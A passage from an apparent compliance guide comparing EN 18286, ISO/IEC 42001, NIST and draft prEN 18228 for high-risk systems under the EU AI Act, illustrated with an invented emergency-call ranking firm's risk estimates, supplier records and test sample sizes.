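| (j) | Communication | 7.3 | Handle contact with authorities, customers and others |
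| (k) | Records | 4.5, 8.7 | Keep system documents, technical documentation and instructions |
| (l) | Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 | Provide staff and means, and control suppliers |
| (m) | Accountability | 5.3.1–5.3.3 | Assign responsibility, including at top management level |

In the title of EN 18286, "quality" means only compliance with regulatory requirements. This is misleading for anyone who knows ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith remarks in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the narrower meaning surprises many people new to regulatory quality systems. A dispatch centre may be delighted with the example firm's product even if the product's quality, in this sense, is poor.

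A provider will probably spend most of its early effort on the compliance strategy in clause 4.4. The draft lists seven essential requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. For each one, the provider selects a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or its own technical solution. For either of the last two, it must justify the choice in the technical documentation and add objective evidence that the result meets the requirement. Since the Commission has cited no standard for these seven requirements, the example firm must write seven justifications.

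Clause 8.4 is stricter than many software teams will be used to. A test plan must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on sale and before releasing any later modification, even one too small to count as substantial under the Act. A firm that releases new software weekly will need to automate much of this work.

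The draft distinguishes quality management system documentation from technical documentation, which firms easily confuse. The quality management system documentation describes procedures common to all the provider's systems. It is for auditors, notified bodies and authorities, and has to be in an official EU language. Technical documentation describes one system in detail. If the example firm put everything about the ranking software into its general quality manual, it would have to rewrite the manual for its second product.

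Management may outsource roles, but the provider remains responsible. One named role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the protective measures. In a 60-person company, this could easily fall to the product manager who also has the sales target. The draft does not forbid this, though it seems a bad idea.

Some of the most demanding passages are only recommendations. The provider "should" consider consulting the people its system could affect, and an annex describes how to plan this, whom to include and how to report back. If direct consultation is impossible, the provider can consult independent experts, human rights organisations or other civil society groups instead. The annex also recommends that a provider studying effects on people first inform them of the material risks and obtain their express consent. The example firm cannot ask someone reporting a house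 fire for consent to a study, so it would have to test on old recordings or simulated calls and explain the departure. Because the annex is informative, the firm could still conform to the standard.

### What Annex ZA covers and leaves out

The presumption of conformity reaches only as far as Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the law. In the draft, the annex lists all 13 points of Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation. There are several gaps:

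- Risk management under Article 17(1)(g) counts as covered only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 requires such a system but does not describe one. The draft refers to prEN 18228, which is itself unfinished.
- Article 17(2), which makes the system proportionate to the provider's size, is marked "Not covered". A small provider can use a simpler procedure because it is small, but it gets no help from the presumption in showing that the procedure is rigorous enough.
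- The draft's annex listed Article 72, on monitoring after release, as a separate entry. The published edition no longer has that entry. Article 17(1)(h) still requires the quality system to include monitoring, but a provider can't point to EN 18286 as proof that it meets the whole of Article 72.
- Clause 9.3.4, on changes that a provider plans and tests in advance, is missing from the list. This matters to firms whose systems keep learning or whose suppliers keep replacing models, since an authority need not presume that their plan for such changes satisfies the Act.

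The annex also omits the clauses on quality policy, planning, staff competence and management review. A provider still has to apply them, because clause 4.1, which the annex lists, requires a quality management system that meets the requirements of the whole document.

The presumption lasts only while the reference stays in the Official Journal. If the Commission withdraws it or cites a new edition, the provider has to check its position again. A new edition is likely at some point because of the comments held over from the enquiry.

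### Whose risks count

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use or develop AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", according to the scope statement in the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026). EN 18286 focuses instead on the people a product could harm. Its draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, without counting the provider's own losses.

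Suppose, for instance, that the example firm finds that its software gives too low a priority to one in 50 urgent calls from people with speech impairments. It estimates a 3 per cent chance per year of a lawsuit costing one million euros, so the expected loss is 30,000 euros a year. Collecting enough recordings to fix the problem would cost 120,000 euros, so the fix is not worth the money from the firm's own point of view.

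That comparison doesn't answer the question under EN 18286, which requires the provider to have a risk management system aimed at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. To judge the severity of a risk to rights, the draft has the provider consider how many people are affected, whether the damage is irreversible, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk. Disabled callers who may die because an ambulance comes late would weigh heavily on both irreversibility and disproportionate risk, even if none of their families sued.

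ISO/IEC 42001 does cover such people. Clause 6 requires the firm to assess effects on individuals and society and to take the result into account when it assesses its risks. A conscientious firm would find the same fault and might well fix it. But the firm sets the threshold for acceptable risk. An auditor can object if the firm skipped the impact assessment, and would find it much harder to object to a documented decision to accept the result.

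### Why the certificate gives no presumption, and what it is good for

The formal reason is that the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, in 2026. The new prefix is likely to cause confusion because it makes the standard look like EU law. The Estonian EVS catalogue shows the difference. Its field for related directives or regulations contains "None" for EN ISO/IEC 42001 and the number of the AI Act for EN 18286.

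ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in substance, beyond the mismatch of goals and definitions that the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to. A provider can leave out controls from Annex A of the standard if it gives reasons. According to Smith, a standard written for the Act may not give providers that discretion, because the legal duty applies to all of them. The certifier and standards publisher BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 and found nothing in either standard that corresponds to the compliance strategy. It also notes that the data management controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are "selectable", and that the Act requires monitoring of a product after sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has an evaluation of the organisation's performance. BSI has an interest in finding a gap, because it sells the standards and training on them, but the texts support its comparison.

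Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 still helps a firm meet EN 18286. EN 18286 adapts its clauses on leadership, policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and the requirement to document failures and corrections is identical in both. A certified firm therefore already has people, forms and habits for these things. It would need to rewrite its policy to commit to the Act's requirements, but it would already have a process for approving policies.

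ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than the draft of EN 18286 in at least one respect, because it requires a programme of internal audits. The draft mentions audit results only as something a management review "should" consider, and has no separate requirement to carry out audits. A provider that follows EN 18286 alone might go years without anyone independent checking whether staff follow the procedures. The example firm adopts the ISO requirement and has an engineer from another team audit the ranking software's records twice a year.

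### Which framework suits which firm

A provider of a high-risk system for the EU market should begin with EN 18286. The provider needs a quality management system anyway, and no other document offers a presumption of conformity for it. The standard applies in every sector. A manufacturer that already has a quality system for its industry, such as one based on ISO 13485 for medical devices, can add the new requirements to that system instead of running two.

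EN 18286 is a poor fit for a company that mainly uses AI or sells systems that are not high-risk. Most of the standard concerns designing, testing and documenting a product for sale. ISO/IEC 42001 covers both developers and users, and makes sense if customers ask for a certificate or if the company already has ISO/IEC 27001 and can combine the audits. Otherwise, much of the effort goes into preparing for an audit that nobody requested.

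The NIST framework suits a firm that wants to start this month. It is free, a firm can use only part of it, and US customers and lawmakers recognise it. Its weakness is that it has no outside check, so two companies can both say they follow it when one has worked through all 72 outcomes with test results and the other has only listed the four functions in a presentation. A buyer who accepts the framework in a tender should therefore ask for the target profile and the evidence behind it.

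A supplier of language models would still have to meet its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, even if it followed EN 18286 or had its management system certified. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can save it from answering the same questionnaire about policies and roles for every customer.

The example firm chooses EN 18286 as its base, because the ranking software is high-risk in Germany. It adds the NIST generative AI profile for Texas and puts off ISO/IEC 42001 until a tender requires it. In the meantime, it adds just one column to its spreadsheet of controls so that it could later turn the list into a statement of applicability. A firm with no German customers would probably have chosen the NIST framework alone.

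### One set of evidence for several frameworks

A firm that follows two or three frameworks should keep a single set of records and mark which requirements each record supports. Separate sets would soon disagree, and an investigator would then ask which one is true. Each record should follow the most specific requirement it supports. A test report with limits and reproducible conditions can also serve a framework that only calls for testing, but a report without those details would not meet the stricter requirement.

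Controlling the language model that the example firm buys from a supplier is a good test of the method, because all the documents address it. Three controls in Annex A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover dividing responsibilities among the parties, making sure that supplied products fit the firm's approach to responsible AI, and taking customers' needs into account. The two outcomes in NIST's Govern 6 are policies for risks from third parties, including infringement of their intellectual property, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. Clause 9.2 of draft EN 18286 covers selecting, monitoring and checking suppliers. Article 25(4) of the AI Act adds a requirement for a written agreement with the supplier.

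| Record kept by the example firm | ISO/IEC 42001, A.10 | NIST Govern 6 | EN 18286, draft clause 9.2 | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement with the model supplier | Supports the division of responsibilities | Supports 6.1 | Supports a recommendation to tell suppliers the requirements | Required |
| Criteria for choosing a supplier, and the assessment | Supports the supplier control | Supports 6.1 | Required | Not required |
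| Acceptance test of each model version | May support the supplier control | Belongs under Measure and Manage | Provider decides which checks are necessary, then must record them | Not required; the agreement can secure the access it needs |
| Regular re-evaluation of the supplier | Supports the supplier control | Belongs mainly under Manage | Required; the provider sets the interval | Not required |
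| Plan for a failure or withdrawal of the model | Not explicit | Required outcome of 6.2 | Not explicit; clause 7.1 covers security of supply | Not required |
| Check for infringement of intellectual property | Not explicit | Part of 6.1 | Not explicit | Not required |

The supplier agreement is the only record that appears in every column, and it serves different purposes across them. The firm starts with the text of Article 25(4), because it has legal force, and lists what it needs from the supplier: notice before a model changes, known weaknesses, test results, and access for its own tests. It then adds a division of responsibilities for ISO/IEC 42001 and a clause on intellectual property for NIST.

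The firm then writes an acceptance test to satisfy clause 9.2. In this invented test, each new model version ranks 2,000 recorded calls, of which 400 were life-threatening. The firm rejects the version if it places more than two of the 400 outside the top group. The test report lists the model version, the recordings, the settings and who approved the result. The firm can also use this report as evidence for the Measure outcomes in Texas and, if it ever seeks a certificate, for the testing and supplier controls of ISO/IEC 42001.

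The draft requires the provider to ensure that supplied components "remain within the control of its quality management system". This is hard to apply to a bought-in model, because a company of 60 people has no say in how a large developer trains its models. The sensible reading is that the firm controls what it accepts by fixing the model version, testing each replacement and keeping the old version until the new one has passed. The firm cannot do this if the supplier changes a model without notice or does not allow customers to fix a version. It should then choose another supplier, whatever management certificates the first one holds.

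### Where mappings mislead

Consultants and software vendors offer tables that map one whole framework to another, often with the percentage of requirements that a firm has already "covered". These tables can save time finding related clauses, but they are dangerous when a firm treats a match between two headings as proof that it has met both requirements.

An annex to the draft of EN 18286 has a table comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001, mostly chapter by chapter, but the table can mislead. It pairs the draft's "Product realization" chapter with "Operation" in ISO/IEC 42001, although the draft's chapter requires verification and validation of each AI system and the ISO/IEC 42001 chapter mainly requires a firm to carry out its plans and repeat its assessments. The table lists nothing opposite the draft's chapter on operation and control, which includes suppliers, changes and incidents, even though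 ISO/IEC 42001 covers suppliers in Annex A.10 and the communication of incidents in A.8. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 and trusted the table would overestimate its progress on testing and might redo its work on suppliers.

A mapping to a control also holds only if the firm has adopted that control. If a firm's statement of applicability excludes the supplier control in A.10, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid for the scope shown, but a tool that marks clause 9.2 of EN 18286 as met because the firm is certified will be wrong. The firm needs to map from its own statement of applicability rather than from the standard's full list of controls.

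Clause 9.2 of EN 18286 requires a provider to have criteria for selecting suppliers, but only recommends telling suppliers what those requirements are. Article 25(4) makes the written agreement compulsory for both sides. Annex ZA connects clause 9.2 to Article 17(1)(l), on resources, and does not mention Article 25. The example firm could therefore follow all the supplier provisions in EN 18286, gain the presumption of conformity for that part of Article 17, and still break the law because its model supplier never signed an agreement.

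Even specialists make mistakes in these cross-references. One passage of the draft gives prEN 18284 as the number of the conformity assessment standard, while a table in the same annex correctly assigns it to data quality. To catch such mistakes, the example firm has someone read both clauses in full for every match it relies on, write one sentence on what the second requires that the first does not, and add what is missing to the record. For the model supplier, this took an afternoon (again an invented figure) and revealed two omissions: the contract gave the firm no access for testing, and nobody had planned what dispatchers should do if the model went offline.

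## Assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable

prEN 18228, an enquiry draft, covers the risk management system that EN 18286 calls for and takes its approach from product safety. A provider works out how its system could hurt people, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, reduces the risks and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The draft sets no limit on how much risk a provider can accept.

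### Where the draft stands

The committee finished the CEN-CENELEC draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The 12-week vote on the draft opened on 7 May 2026, and no result appears to be public yet. In Germany, the comment period for a bilingual edition ran until 11 November.

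The result of the enquiry on prEN 18228 will affect the timetable. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, ETUC reports. It drew 1,288 comments, and too few national members were in favour, representing too little of the population, so it had to go through a formal vote. It reached the Official Journal eight and a half months after the enquiry ended. The enquiry on prEN 18228 was due to close at the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standard in mid-April 2027. The catalogue entry for the draft gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Both dates fall after 28 February, when the Commission's request expires.

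### From purpose to hazard

Like the draft of EN 18286, the CEN-CENELEC draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Its definition of harm is narrower, covering injury or damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of these. The probability accounts for the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, so a dispatcher who can spot a wrongly ranked call in time lowers the risk.

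The draft covers the criteria for acceptable risk in clause 4, before the analysis in clause 6. This order is sensible because a firm that has already seen its results will be tempted to set the limits just above them. The example firm's management sets two criteria (these and all later figures about the firm and its customers are invented). No single hazard may seriously harm more than 2.5 people per 10,000 urgent calls, and all hazards together may not harm more people than dispatching without the software does.

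The analysis begins with the software's intended purpose, which is to rank waiting calls for trained dispatchers, who decide which call to take. It then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or unintentional. On a busy night, dispatchers may stop reading the call summaries and take whichever call is at the top. A centre may cut a staff post because the software saves time. The draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the deployed system. This seems to include callers, some of whom may learn which words move a call up the queue.

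The firm then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. In its main case, the hazard is that the software can rank an urgent call low. The risk scenario is a chain of events in which a man having a heart attack describes it as a pulled muscle, the software puts him ninth in the queue, and the dispatcher works down from the top. The hazardous situation is his wait for an answer, and the harm is death or lasting heart damage. By writing out the chain, the firm sees that it could improve the ranking, limit the wait or make the dispatcher more likely to check. An annex to the draft gives examples of such chains, and Portail Qualité lists a separate AI risk management checklist as under development.

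### Estimating the main risk

Suppose a county dispatch centre that uses the software receives 200,000 calls a year, of which 5 per cent, or 10,000, are urgent. The software ranks 1 per cent of the urgent calls, or 100, too low. The firm has to establish this rate by testing. Dispatchers catch 80 per cent of these errors in time, which leaves 20 delayed calls. If one delay in ten causes serious harm, the errors seriously harm two people a year.

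To judge whether two is a lot, the firm uses the centre's older records to estimate how many urgent calls dispatchers delayed when they worked without the software. It arrives at 30 a year. If one in ten of those delays also led to serious harm, three people a year would have been seriously harmed.

| Errors that dispatchers catch | Urgent calls delayed a year | People seriously harmed a year | Compared with three a year without the software |
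|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 fewer |
| 80% | 20 | 2 | 1 fewer |
| 50%, because they trust the ranking | 50 | 5 | 2 more |

The centre does equally well with or without the software when dispatchers catch 70 per cent of its errors, and worse with it when they catch fewer, although the software is equally accurate in every row of the table. More accurate software may not help much if dispatchers check less carefully, as people tend to do when they rarely find a mistake. If the firm halves the error rate to 0.5 per cent but dispatchers then catch only 60 per cent of errors, 20 calls are still delayed and two people are still harmed.

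The catch rate is also the hardest figure to obtain. The firm can plant errors in a simulated shift, but dispatchers who know they are being tested will probably watch more closely than usual. Calls that confuse the software, such as those in which the caller mumbles or plays down the pain, may also confuse people. If so, a catch rate measured on obvious planted errors would be too high.

The firm will not be able to correct its estimate quickly from experience. If the true average were five people a year and the cases were independent, about one year in eight would still bring two cases or fewer. The firm would therefore learn little from a quiet first year about which row of the table applies to it.

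### Reducing the risk and judging what remains

At a catch rate of 80 per cent, the main hazard harms two people per 10,000 urgent calls, which meets the firm's first criterion. The firm may still have to reduce the risk further, because Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, whatever limit they have set themselves. For risks they cannot eliminate, providers must add control measures where appropriate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The draft also has a clause on this hierarchy of risk control.

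For the example firm, a design measure would be to stop the software from ranking any call low when it is unsure of the transcript. A control measure would be an alarm that sounds when a low-ranked call goes unanswered for a minute. An information measure would be a page in the manual warning that the software puts one urgent call in 100 in the wrong place. The page costs almost nothing, but it works only if a tired dispatcher remembers it, which is a good reason to rank it last of the three.

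After introducing a measure, the provider verifies it, evaluates the residual risk and checks that it has dealt with every risk it identified. A measure can also create a new hazard. For example, dispatchers will learn to ignore an alarm that goes off every few minutes.

The provider then evaluates the overall residual risk, which can be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own. The example firm has two smaller hazards. Calls that the software ranks too high delay urgent ones and harm 0.7 people a year, and outages harm another 0.5. The main hazard harms two, so the total is 3.2. Each hazard is within the limit of 2.5, but together they harm more people than the three a year who were harmed before the software was introduced. The firm therefore adds the alarm, which raises the catch rate to 85 per cent. This reduces the harm from the main hazard to 1.5 people a year and the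 total to 2.7.

The firm now meets both criteria on average, but not for callers with speech impairments. The software ranks one in 50 of their urgent calls too low, twice the general rate. Even with the alarm, the main hazard harms three of these callers per 10,000 urgent calls, which is over the limit. The other two hazards bring the total to 4.2, so these callers are worse off than before if dispatchers used to serve them as well as anyone else. Article 9(9) of the Act requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and the draft counts people with protected characteristics, such as a disability, among those groups. The firm would therefore find it hard to defend meeting a criterion only on average.

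### Interference with rights

A firm can count deaths and injuries, but rights are harder to fit into the same calculation because the draft treats an interference with a right as harm even if nobody suffers any detriment. Suppose the software infers every caller's state of health without a proper legal basis. This interferes with the right to data protection on all 200,000 calls, including those where the ambulance came sooner as a result. The probability of harm is 100 per cent, but the firm cannot judge from that figure whether the practice is acceptable. A court would ask whether the interference has a basis in law and whether it is necessary and proportionate.

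The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which permit interference under certain conditions. It makes no sense to look for a tolerable number of violations a year for an absolute right. The draft also distinguishes rights that private companies must respect as well as the state. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), includes an annex on who is legally obliged to respect fundamental rights and how to judge the extent of an interference. In the example, the county must respect some rights that do not legally bind the firm, so one fault in the software could be a violation by the county but not by the firm.

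A firm that grades severity on a common scale from one to five also has to decide whether unlawful inferences about 200,000 people are worse than one late ambulance. The draft does not require such a scale, since a note to its definition of severity states that no numerical measure is implied. Some ranking is clearly possible, though. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the Act uses the negative impact on fundamental rights to sort AI systems into levels of risk. But legislators ranked whole classes of use and had a democratic mandate, while a product team would be grading its own product.

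The example firm assesses interferences with rights separately from other harms and benefits. It first asks a lawyer whether each interference is lawful, and drops the function if it is not. It then ranks the lawful interferences by how many people they affect and whether the effects are reversible. The result is less tidy than a single score, but nobody can use it to argue that faster ambulances make up for a privacy violation.

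### Assessments by other people and for other purposes

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, defines risk differently. It follows the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad, so the example firm's risk register could include a price rise by its model supplier or the chance of winning a large tender. Neither would belong in a file under prEN 18228, which explicitly excludes risks that organisations face. Harm to callers would appear in both, but under ISO/IEC 23894 it is included because the firm has made safety one of its objectives.

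This difference makes ISO/IEC 23894 a poor substitute for the European draft, and the committee seems to have agreed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, one of them apparently the standard on risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 is still useful to firms looking for hazards, because its annexes list common sources of AI risk, such as the level of automation and problems with training data.

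ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment, in which a firm assesses how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. The firm describes the system, its data, its intended and unintended uses and the people it affects, then records the benefits, the harms and the measures it will take. The guidance also covers when to repeat the assessment and who should approve it. For the ranking software, the assessment would include effects that a list of hazards tends to miss. For example, people may lose trust in the emergency number once they know that a machine sorts the calls. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has to assess such effects and can use ISO/IEC 42005 as a guide.

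The third assessment is the deployer's. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Banks that score creditworthiness and companies that price life or health insurance must do so too. The county dispatch centre is covered, while the centres in Texas are not. The assessment has to describe:

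- how the centre will use the software in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect
- which specific harms these groups could suffer, given what the provider has disclosed
- how staff will supervise the software
- what the centre will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The centre then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. It may rely on an assessment that the provider has already carried out, but copying one would be a mistake here because only the centre knows how many dispatchers work at night and how long the queue gets. Those two factors largely determine whether the dispatchers catch 80 per cent of the errors or 50. The firm should give the centre the break-even figure of 70 per cent, since the centre cannot calculate it without the error rate.

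The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to these assessments in December 2025. As ETUC summarises it, the guide calls for structured discussion of how severe and likely the effects are, with the participation of the people affected or their representatives, and for openness towards the public. It treats the assessment as a milestone in deciding whether to deploy the system. Article 27 is weaker on this point, because it lists what the deployer must describe but sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon deployment.

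### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The CEN-CENELEC draft standard prEN 18228 requires each provider to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but names no acceptable level. The word "objective" can mislead, because a lax limit can be as objective as a strict one. The example firm's limit of 2.5 people per 10,000 urgent calls is objective in that anyone can check whether the software meets it, and the same would be true of a limit of 25.

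There are decent reasons for leaving the number out. The draft has to work for exam marking, border control and emergency calls, and no single figure could cover all of them. Good practice also improves, so a fixed limit would soon become too lenient. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set their own criteria, and the industry has used it for years. The draft still limits providers' choice. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "based on the current values of society", from which *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) infers a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing products misrank one urgent call in 500, the example firm will struggle to defend misranking one in 100.

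The objection is that the company that profits from selling a system also decides how many people it may harm. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the Act's provision on acceptable risk as a normative statement about how much risk European society is prepared to bear. A product manager has no special authority to speak for society on that, and a standards committee doesn't have much either. The European Ombudsman, in a letter about a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), considers that AI standards involve broader choices about safety and rights as well as technical ones. This is a reason not to let engineers set the acceptable level of risk, but the draft gives that choice to someone with a greater interest in the outcome.

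The comparison with medical devices is also limited because an outside body examines the riskier devices before sale and can challenge the manufacturer's criteria, while most providers of Annex III systems, including the example firm, assess themselves. Once the Commission cites the standard, these providers will also have the presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks a limit is too generous will have to show why. It could appeal to the values of society or the state of the art, but it would have no numerical limit to cite.

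Fixed limits exist elsewhere. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that industry may impose on members of the public. Such a limit lets outsiders compare products and stops providers from choosing a limit that suits them. However, it is not entirely neutral, because somebody has to choose which population to divide the number of people harmed by. If the county has 400,000 residents, the worst row of the table, with five people seriously harmed, comes to one resident in 80,000. The software would be well within the British limit even though it would harm more people than having no software at all.

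This suggests that comparing risks with the situation before the system was introduced is more useful than setting a universal number. Without naming a level, the standard could require every provider to make this comparison, report results for vulnerable groups separately, and disclose its criteria to deployers. Numerical limits would fit better in standards for a single use, such as emergency calls, where people can agree on what to count. However, a provider can make almost any product look good against a badly run service, and some uses have no earlier service to compare with. Developers of the most capable models have the second problem when they set risk thresholds for abilities no earlier system had. A dispatch centre has its own record to compare with and need not wait for the standard. It can ask for the firm's criteria in the tender and write its own limit into the contract.

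## Testing a system and documenting the results

The example firm's risk assessment assumes that the software ranks 1 per cent of urgent calls too low. The firm has to test whether that is true and keep evidence that others can check. Articles 10 to 15 of the AI Act determine what the evidence must show. No cited standard supplies the details yet, so providers have to design their own tests.

### What Articles 10 to 15 ask for

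| Article | What the provider must show | Draft standard | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data | The data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible; the provider has looked for harmful bias and acted on it | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| 11, documentation | A technical file proves compliance before the system goes on sale | None of its own; EN 18286 covers part | EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
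| 12, records | The system logs relevant events automatically | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry from May 2026; final draft |
| 13, transparency | Deployers can understand the output and know the system's limits | prEN 18229-2 | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German edition of September 2026 |
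| 15, accuracy and robustness | Performance is appropriate and holds up when there are errors and faults | prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | German projects opened in August 2026 |

Article 15 also covers resistance to attack, which has its own draft standard, prEN 18282. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so the example firm's instructions will have to include the error rate it claims.

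The two draft data standards have moved slowly. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet, lists both as under development, and neither was finished by October. The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to tie data measures to the risks a provider has identified, and to specify what evidence it needs to justify its choice of quality metrics. For the example firm, that would mean showing that its recordings, however numerous, include enough callers who are hard to understand.

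Buyers of prEN 18229 should check the part number, because its second part used to cover accuracy and robustness. The project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has that title above an abstract about transparency, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives transparency as the subject. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, free and non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, also uses the old title. DIN opened separate projects for the new accuracy part and for robustness on 4 August 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, an accuracy draft that went to enquiry in January 2027 would be cited in January 2028, a month after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

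### Logging what the system does

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrotechnical association VDE, logs under Article 12 are meant to reveal emerging risks and significant modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let deployers follow the system's operation.

The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers how a provider identifies the events to log, keeps that choice under review, and stores and protects the records. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for the technical details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this split as deliberate, with the international standard providing the specification and the European one linking it to the Act. According to VDE, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has systems log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Error records include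 the severity, any retries and the fallback the system used. The draft does not prescribe a fixed format.

prEN 18229-1 makes ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and prEN 18228 part of its own requirements, so a provider cannot conform to it without also applying them. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the forecast publication date for the European version, but the entry still shows the enquiry stage of November 2025 and may be out of date.

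For each call, the example firm logs the time, the software version, the transcript and the rank the software assigned. It also logs each time a dispatcher takes a lower-ranked call first. Those entries help the firm estimate how many of the software's errors dispatchers catch, which is the figure its risk assessment depends on most, but someone must still establish later which calls were urgent. The logs also contain a lot of health data. The Act requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, while data protection law limits how long they may hold identifiable records, so the firm needs a deletion date as well as a minimum retention period.

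### Which test standards exist

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product works for its intended use. The ranking software could meet its specification and still fail validation because the specification didn't cover callers who whisper.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys the available methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods. An engineer states a property, for instance that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the result, and a program tries to prove it. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*,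 covers statistical methods, which examine a wide range of inputs but prove nothing about the rest.

The example firm can't use the formal methods on its supplier's language model, because they require access to the network itself, but it can use statistical ones. It alters recorded calls by adding traffic noise, dropping every twentieth word or replacing "chest pain" with "a funny feeling", then counts how often the ranking changes. The choice of disturbances matters more than their number, because testing a thousand variations in background noise doesn't show whether the ranking changes when a caller plays down the symptoms.

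Other ISO/IEC documents are closer to the firm's product but are unfinished. Portail Qualité lists as under development the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language-processing systems, and a successor to TS 4213 that covers regression, clustering and recommendation as well as classification. A European draft on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281, was open for enquiry from March to May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC, but it does not help with telephone calls.

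In the United States, NIST calls this work TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In July 2025 it published an outline for a "zero draft", a text that it develops with public comment and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. AI 800-2, a NIST draft from January 2026, gives advice on automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing the benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's ARIA programme combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and trials with ordinary users. The user trials are the most relevant to a dispatch centre, where the outcome depends on what people do with the ranking.

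### How many calls the example firm must test

The firm wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its software misranks fewer than 1 per cent of urgent calls (all figures about the firm are invented). It takes a random sample of past calls, asks emergency doctors to decide which were urgent, and runs the software on them.

If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of ranking one urgent call correctly would be 0.99, and the chance of ranking 299 correctly in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495. For 298 calls it is just over 0.05. So if the firm tests 299 urgent calls and finds no error, it can rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more at the 95 per cent level. Software with an error rate that high would pass the test less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that software that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

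If the firm allows one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none. The required number is then 473, since 0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² ≈ 0.0498.

Only 5 per cent of calls are urgent, so the firm would have to sample about 5,980 calls to get 299 urgent ones on average. About half of all samples that size would contain too few, but a sample of 6,600 has a better than 95 per cent chance of containing enough. The firm could save work by searching the archive for calls that ended with an ambulance, but it would then miss the urgent calls that nobody recognised, which are probably the hardest to rank.

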